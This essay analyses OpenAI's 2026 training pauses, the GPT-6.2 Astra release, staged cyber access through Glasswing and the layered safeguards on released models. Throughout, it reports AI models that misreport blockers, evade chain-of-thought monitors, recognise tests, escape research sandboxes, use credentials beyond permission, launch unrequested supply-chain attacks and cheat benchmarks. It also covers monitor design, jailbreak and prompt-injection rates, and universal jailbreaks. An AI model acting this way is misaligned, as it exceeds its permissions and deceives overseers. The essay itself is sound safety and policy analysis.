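Shelving the model was probably better than releasing it and relying on OpenAI's monitors to catch the violations, the approach OpenAI had taken in part with GPT-6 Astra. More violations mean more interruptions for customers, and a monitor is more likely to miss violations if the model misreports what it has done. The decision is also the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a planned product, not just delaying it, because of the model's behaviour.

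### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If the wait closed the gap between ability and safety, the new model should be clearly better on the faults that led OpenAI to shelve the old one, but the published evidence is mixed.

GPT-6.2 Astra is certainly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests on recently published flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, it ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5%. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

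OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's summary is more modest about alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and comments on its main findings. OpenAI found that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving work as agents. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they resisted jailbreaks less well. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts.

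GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's standard in September, so similar results on scope suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra meets it too. Its reporting is harder to defend, because OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra for how it described its work to users, and the model it released instead is worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this fault, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's overview mainly compares it with GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't tell from those comparisons how much OpenAI achieved in the 50 days.

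OpenAI responded to the weaknesses mostly with external controls. After the jailbreak results, it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. It acknowledges that its stricter limits block some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work it permits. It is still investigating why the new models omit obstacles.

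OpenAI also took precautions before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex. It evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the self-improvement rating plainly, but he does not expect that the precautions "would be enough if it mattered most".

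The most important disagreement is about the alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that flat scores from one model to the next are bad news, because later models are better at recognising tests and the problems they face are getting harder. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will score as safer than it is.

OpenAI has evidence that complicates this. In its study, models that often metagame, meaning they reason about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. That is the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well just for the tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore still seem useful for comparing models, though the study looked at warnings and may not apply to a model that is hiding something serious. OpenAI itself treats test awareness as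 a reason it could overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour.

OpenAI bases its release decisions on test scores and on what it sees during training and internal use, where monitors flag suspicious behaviour and staff decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Much of this evidence is internal, so outsiders can't judge how far it supported the release.

On the published measures, GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability rose sharply while its alignment stayed about level and its resistance to jailbreaks fell. A strict supporter of pausing would have held it back too. OpenAI answers that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet", so the model and its safeguards together may be safe enough even if the model alone is no safer. That argument is reasonable when the risk is misuse by the public. It is weaker when the risk is misalignment, because OpenAI's monitors are one of the main safeguards and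 GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading some of them.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a monetary figure.

The only figure it gave was a monitoring overhead of roughly 20%, though this varies greatly between workloads. Small classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, then pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These review the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards.

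The 20% overhead applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total. But the overhead continues for as long as the models run. Over a ten-week training run that consisted entirely of monitored inference, monitoring would use as much computing as two more weeks of the same work. Permanent monitoring can therefore easily cost more than a short pause, and the pauses were probably not the most expensive part of what OpenAI did in 2026.

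Shelving the release must also have cost the company sales, although GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models remained available. Security researchers lost out too, because the replacement they got helps them less than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Whether the pauses did any good

The obvious criticism is that these were not really pauses. After the August announcement, Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". The companies used the milder word "pacing". OpenAI's longest complete stop to reinforcement learning on a set of models lasted two weeks. OpenAI also decided when each pause began, what it covered and whether the evidence justified a restart, and it had a strong commercial interest in those decisions.

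OpenAI can reply with a list of repairs, some of which outsiders can check. During the September tests, its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used it to run their own code on systems built with popular web software such as Node.js. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI told them about the flaw, they published a record of it and released the fix, which also benefited people who had never used an OpenAI model.

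OpenAI's internal repairs are harder to confirm, and METR and Redwood Research had not verified the patches for the flaws they reported. One of those flaws would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That matters because OpenAI's assurance about its October restart depends partly on its monitors.

The sequence of events supports both sides. OpenAI spent two weeks in August strengthening its research environments and testing them with attacks, then restarted its largest run on August 28. Twenty-three days later, a model got out through a configuration error. Agents then found further ways out, at least some of which had probably existed in August, so OpenAI had restarted before its environments were secure.

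But the August work also seems to have limited the damage. OpenAI had extended its monitoring during the pause, and in September its monitors alerted staff within 15 minutes. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was in the top category, they missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline by about two hours. OpenAI later claimed it can halt a workload within 35 seconds, but that figure doesn't include the time staff take to decide to halt it.

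The pause removed most of the risk that an agent would escape while OpenAI staff looked for holes in its environment. OpenAI could have made many of the same repairs without stopping, since companies patch running systems all the time, but every day that capable agents run in an environment with unknown ways out is another chance for one of them to leave. The pause may also have sped up the repairs, because researchers waiting to resume their work had a reason to help.

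The pauses were therefore useful, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI will stop for as long as necessary. OpenAI could make that more believable by publishing the restart test before running it and letting an outsider confirm the result. The September pause came closest to this standard because its test produced failures that OpenAI had to fix, but the public did not learn about the test until three weeks after training had resumed.

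### The case for stopping training altogether

Some people think short pauses don't address the real problem. The repairs of 2026 were mostly to containment and monitoring, which limit what a badly behaved model can do, and did much less to make the models trustworthy. On this view, patching sandboxes and then training a stronger model doesn't solve the problem, because the same sandboxes then have to hold a model that is harder to contain.

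GPT-6.2 Astra gives this argument some support. It recognises tests more often than its predecessor and is better at evading some monitors, so each restart may depend on weaker evidence than the one before. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, "for now". He expects that monitoring the chain of thought will soon have little value where it matters most, and he sees no plan at OpenAI to fix this. If he is right, it is safest to pause while the monitors still work, because a developer that waits for them to fail may not notice when they do.

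Supporters of a full stop can also point out that research could continue during one. Today's models already deceive users and exceed their permissions, so researchers have plenty to study without building stronger ones.

Research done during a pause may not carry over to later models. If evidence from one generation of models may not hold for the next, a method that makes current models honest may not work on later ones either. Researchers could spend years on existing models and still face much of the original uncertainty when training resumed. Supporters can answer that researchers would at least understand existing models far better, and that a method nobody can get to work on a weaker model is unlikely to work on a stronger one.

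A full stop also needs a condition for ending it, or it becomes a permanent ban. The condition would have to be stricter than the ones OpenAI used, for example that developers can verify a model's goals without relying on the model to behave naturally in tests. Nobody knows how long meeting that condition would take. If the stop lasted years, society would lose far more than in an 11-day pause, including whatever new models could have contributed to medicine and science. Whether a stop is worth that loss depends mainly on how likely one thinks a model is to cause a catastrophe that containment can't prevent.

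OpenAI does not reject pausing in principle. In September it called for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", even if that meant model capabilities advanced more slowly. It has not said what evidence would convince it that the time had come to stop.

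## Whether limited access gives defenders a useful head start

Supporters of staged access claim that defenders who get a model first can repair a useful share of the world's software before attackers have anything as good. The head start lasts from defenders' first access until the model is broadly released or a comparable model appears elsewhere, whichever comes first. It helps only if, in that time, people find the flaws and write patches, and users install them.

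### Lead time and patching speed

As an illustration, suppose patches are ready on the first day, and half of the remaining unpatched systems install them every two months. A two-month head start would then protect 50% of systems, and a six-month one 87.5%. In general, a head start of t months protects a share of 1 − 0.5^(t/h), where h is the number of months it takes half of the unpatched systems to install the patches. The table applies this formula to other assumed values.

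| Head start | Remaining systems halve every month | Every two months | Every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 4 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 98% | 87.5% | 65% |

Patching twice as fast helps defenders as much as doubling a developer's lead over its rivals. The developer can speed up patching by paying people to write and test patches, but it can't control when rivals catch up.

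Assuming that patches are ready on the first day is generous. If finding and fixing the flaws takes a month, the two-month lead protects 29% of systems instead of 50%, while the six-month lead loses less, protecting 82% instead of 87.5%. The formula also covers only the flaws that defenders fix. If they fix 40% of those an attacker's model could find, a six-month lead with no patch delay closes about 35% of the openings (0.4 × 0.875).

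Real patching is also less regular than the formula assumes. Browsers mostly update themselves within days or weeks, while some machines in hospitals and factories never get an update, so the last systems take much longer than predicted.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models matter most here, because attackers can strip out their safeguards and nobody can cut off access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It found a gap of 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months.

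The index measures general ability, so it doesn't directly show how far open models trail at hacking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects adds that the index tests every model in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

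The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber ability directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

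AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar lag of about 5.7 months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

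The head start from Claude Mythos Preview can be measured from 7 April, when Anthropic gave the model to its first Project Glasswing partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so a second developer matched Anthropic on that test within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, after nine weeks. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The weights came out about 20 weeks after Glasswing began.

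By the strict definition, the head start lasted less than a month if GPT-5.5 counts as comparable, and nine weeks if it doesn't. That definition probably understates the head start, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 run on their developers' servers and helped attackers only when safeguards failed. GLM-5.3 had no such protection once people could download it, so late August is a more realistic end date.

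Even that date can be disputed. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, states that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models.

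Independent results are more mixed. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Scores on familiar software may therefore exaggerate its skill. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matched GLM-5.3 to closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would put it level with models from around January or February, before Mythos Preview, which would mean defenders still had a lead over open models.

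If the head start did end in late August, the first partners had nearly five months, and the 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had less than three. Assuming that the share of unprotected systems halves every two months, with no delay for repairs, the longer period would protect about 80% of systems and the shorter one about 63%. The two weeks that Z.ai gave its own partners would protect about 15%.

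### What Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing's partners reported the largest numbers, but outsiders can check very few of them. Anthropic said that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In its update, Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

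While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla is close to the best case for staged access because it owns the code, has a security team and can send updates straight to its users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the gain both to the model and to big improvements in how its staff directed the models and filtered their output.

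Outsiders can follow the results in open-source software, where repairs went far more slowly. Anthropic scans open-source projects and publishes a running count on a dashboard. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In early September, within days of GLM-5.3's release, the patch count was 421. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that a model had flagged. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

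VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched but the ledger doesn't show as fixed. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is still small.

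Anthropic's ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as bugs that match another of Anthropic's own findings. They therefore don't support VulnCheck's suggestion that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Garrity (2026) gives better evidence of outside discovery in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which found that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers, has also seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too.

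Many of the reports also mattered less than Anthropic's early figures suggested. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, said 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. External security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it wouldn't release (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

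Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A comparison in Anthropic's May update also suggests that repairs were the bottleneck. Companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were fixing their own code. Open-source projects would therefore have gained more from extra people to write patches than from a longer head start. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, and this suggests that defenders could have done much of this work without a restricted model.

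### From a patch to a protected user

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. The average presumably leaves out the unpatched bugs, so it probably understates how long patching takes.

Large companies are releasing security fixes much faster. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, had shipped more than 5,100 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In 2025 it averaged around 100 a month. Much of the increase comes from AI tools in general, so not all of it can be attributed to Glasswing. The extra fixes also give administrators more to test and install, and they may fall behind.

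Installation speed is the term with the least evidence. The two-month halving time is an assumption, and the true figure varies widely between products. Disclosure practices give a rough idea of how quickly software makers expect users to install patches. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly.

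Those waiting periods may no longer protect anyone, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried the same approach with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model turned published fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before Mozilla had shipped an update that users could install to protect themselves. Google found at least one criminal operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

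Systems that remain unpatched when the lead ends are worse off than before it began, because attackers now have both a capable model and a public record of fixes to learn from. If 12.5% of Firefox's 200 million users hadn't updated, that would be 25 million people. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

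Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after writing them. OpenSSH now plans more frequent releases instead of saving fixes up. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. These patches arrive sooner but are more likely to break something, which a hospital may fear as much as an attack.

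### Biology has no patch

The calculation doesn't apply well to biology, where there is no update to install. After a vetted biologist learns from a model how someone might make a pathogen more dangerous, someone still has to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to people before anyone is protected. If protection reached half of the remaining unprotected people every two years, again an assumed figure, a six-month head start would protect 16% of them, or nobody if the vaccine took a year to develop.

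Some defenders could use a few months' head start. Companies that make DNA to order could improve how they screen customers, and health agencies could expand testing for outbreaks. But they could do most of this without early access to a particular model, so these improvements are a weak reason for staging a release.

The lead is also harder to measure. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. For this kind of knowledge, the useful lead has probably already gone, although answering questions is much easier than producing a pathogen in a laboratory.

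Restrictions on dangerous biological help therefore have to work mainly by keeping that help from attackers. In cybersecurity, a developer can reasonably plan to relax its limits once defenders have had time to patch. There may be no such date in biology, so lifting a limit after a few months would need a different justification, such as better safeguards.

### Evidence that staged access worked

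The most convincing evidence would come from testing old software with a newer model. An independent tester could run GLM-5.3 on the versions of partners' products in use in April and in late August, and count the exploitable flaws in each. A large drop would show that defenders had removed openings that attackers could otherwise have used. The tester would also need to run the same test on similar products whose makers had no early access, since the whole industry patched faster in 2026.

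Running the models that were public in April on the same older versions would also help. If those models found most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, defenders could have used them instead, and the restriction gave them little benefit. Partners could make either test more useful by publishing the date of each fix and the share of users who had installed it by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

Counts of exploited flaws are much harder to interpret. VulnCheck linked Anthropic to 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and found that attackers had used only two. It took this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the count would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time. Attackers use very few catalogued flaws anyway. Of about 95,000 entries from 2026, only around 200 had reached the US government's list of exploited flaws by mid-November. Records of attackers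 trying flaws that partners had already fixed would be better evidence, because they would show attacks that early repairs had stopped.

The late-October wave of critical flaw disclosures, which some called "Black October", could provide a harder test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise then, though he sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. If the damage fell mostly on software whose makers had no early access, that would support both staged access and extending it to more software makers. The head start probably achieved little if partners' products fared no better than the rest.

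## Whether safeguards make broad release safe enough

Defenders lose any head start once the developer opens the model to everyone, and the public then relies on the model's safeguards. On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of what models can do with safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

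The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, which is a good answer if those safeguards work.

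### The layers on a released model

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, including training the model to refuse prohibited requests and to stay within the limits of its task.

A fast classifier running alongside the model checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with OpenAI's rules and can block it. In riskier settings, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and the system holds back the text while it is checked separately for harm.

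OpenAI also looks at account activity over time, since a single conversation may reveal little. It can move a suspicious account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it.

The misalignment monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions in the background rather than approving each step in advance. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the task.

The table lists a published result for each kind of protection. The biology result for refusals and classifiers combined comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The other results come from OpenAI's own tests.

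| Protection | Result for GPT-6 Astra | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | The model alone |
| Trained respect for limits | Attacked no decoys (GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% of tests) | The model alone, with safeguards watching but not blocking |
| Refusals and classifiers together | Refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones | A version with safeguards on |
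| Account restrictions | Scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe biology responses | The stricter setting, but not whether OpenAI applies it to the right accounts |
| Misalignment monitor | Caught every decoy attack that OpenAI instructed Astra to make | A monitor that could see both reasoning and actions |

None of these figures measures the whole system against a persistent attacker.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

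OpenAI's refusal test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. Astra's score of 91.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is skewed in Astra's favor because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. OpenAI said the older models' low scores were expected. The result also doesn't mean that 8.5% of criminals' requests would succeed in practice, since these prompts were unusually hard and the classifiers were off. But a fixed set of prompts can't include jailbreaks invented after launch.

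OpenAI built the decoy test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and planted in the surrounding infrastructure an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. A model that kept failing the assigned problem therefore had a reason to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in about 56% of tests, and in 59.6% when OpenAI later ran an updated version. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

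This is good evidence that Astra's training carried over to one kind of temptation, because OpenAI had not trained it on such decoys. But the test used only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low true rate. A model that made no attempt in 300 independent runs, for example, could still have a true rate as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

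Astra did less well when the stakes were lower. In simulated office work, it tried to get round warnings such as access-denied messages in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra read Slack messages using a credential it had no clear permission to use. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra tends to reveal less in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Socket concluded in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra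 behaved better in these tests but might not stay within its scope in every setting.

### The UK test of unrequested attacks

AISI tested whether the models would launch attacks without being asked. It gave them difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

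GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people depend on), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate was much higher, at 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

How often Astra misbehaves depends heavily on its instructions. In AISI's pre-launch tests, reported in OpenAI's system card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Customers can therefore reduce the risk by stating limits clearly, but many won't think of every limit in advance.

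Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it doesn't protect anyone if the model goes ahead without a real answer.

AISI based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI had earlier given agents internet access during its own tests, and some went after real targets. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that most of the reported cases involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol running without its cyber classifiers.

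### Why both sets of results can hold

The 91.5% figure measures whether Astra refuses prohibited requests. AISI measured what Astra does when nobody has asked for anything prohibited, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The decoy test results are harder to reconcile with AISI's, because both tests give a model a problem it can't solve and check whether it goes out of bounds. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. OpenAI's decoys were services close to the assigned task, while AISI's simulation seemed to offer the whole internet, so Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning a general rule against going out of bounds.

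Skill probably explains part of the gap too. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been nearly as willing to attack but less able to succeed.

Astra may also have realised that AISI's environment was simulated. It often considered this in its reasoning and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its target is simulated, the result is much less worrying. But AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't much protection.

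The two results support OpenAI's claim that Astra respects limits better than its predecessor in many settings, but they don't show that it does so reliably. OpenAI can answer that AISI tested Astra without all its safeguards. That answer is strong for misuse, where the classifiers provide much of the protection, but weaker for misalignment, because OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional one. AISI's test therefore found a weakness in the protection OpenAI relies on most. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be needed, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

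### How repeated attempts add up

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, 8.5% of attempts got past the refusal layer. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59).

The other layers can reduce this chance a lot. If we assume that a classifier would independently stop 90% of what got past the refusals, the chance over ten attempts would fall to about 8% (1 − 0.9915^10 ≈ 0.08). If OpenAI had no classifier but closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be about 23% (1 − 0.915^3 ≈ 0.23).

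Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past a classifier trained on similar examples. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a hopeless request will do worse.

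Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring how often repeated attempts succeed. The security firm Gray Swan did this for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect an agent. It gave attackers 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% matches the figure in the refusal example only by coincidence.

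The ten-attempt calculation is far too optimistic if attackers have a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests, because most of their requests may then succeed. AISI's testers found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI could bypass every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

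How much a single success matters depends on the type of harm. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If that person needed ten successful answers and each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, they would need about 118 attempts on average (10 / 0.085), giving OpenAI many chances to notice. In cybersecurity, one working exploit may be enough, which leaves much less room for error.

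### False alarms and interrupted work

Stricter filters stop more attackers but also more legitimate users, who vastly outnumber the attackers. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the flagged sessions would be legitimate.

A flag is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a developer that banned every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people. This is a good reason to follow a fast classifier with a slower check. If the second check cleared 90% of the legitimate sessions and none of the malicious ones, about 500 legitimate users would still be flagged, accounting for 84% of the remaining flags.

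SecureBio found the same trade-off in practice. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful biology requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for its predecessor. Refusing nearly all harmful requests would probably block many more legitimate biologists.

Safeguards restrict security defenders more than most users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 7.4% of requests for authorised security testing with its standard safeguards and 76.9% under the relaxed Daybreak Blue settings. For proof-of-concept exploits, the figures were 2.4% and 92%. OpenAI evidently considers much of this work legitimate, but at the end of November, Blue approval by itself didn't relax Astra's safeguards.

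Users had similar trouble with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At first, the company did not tell users when a safeguard that limited help with building frontier language models was affecting their work. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). It also warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers. When Fable 5 returned after its suspension, a new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

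Anthropic has since reduced the problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules on permitted biology content in more detail and retrained the classifier on them.

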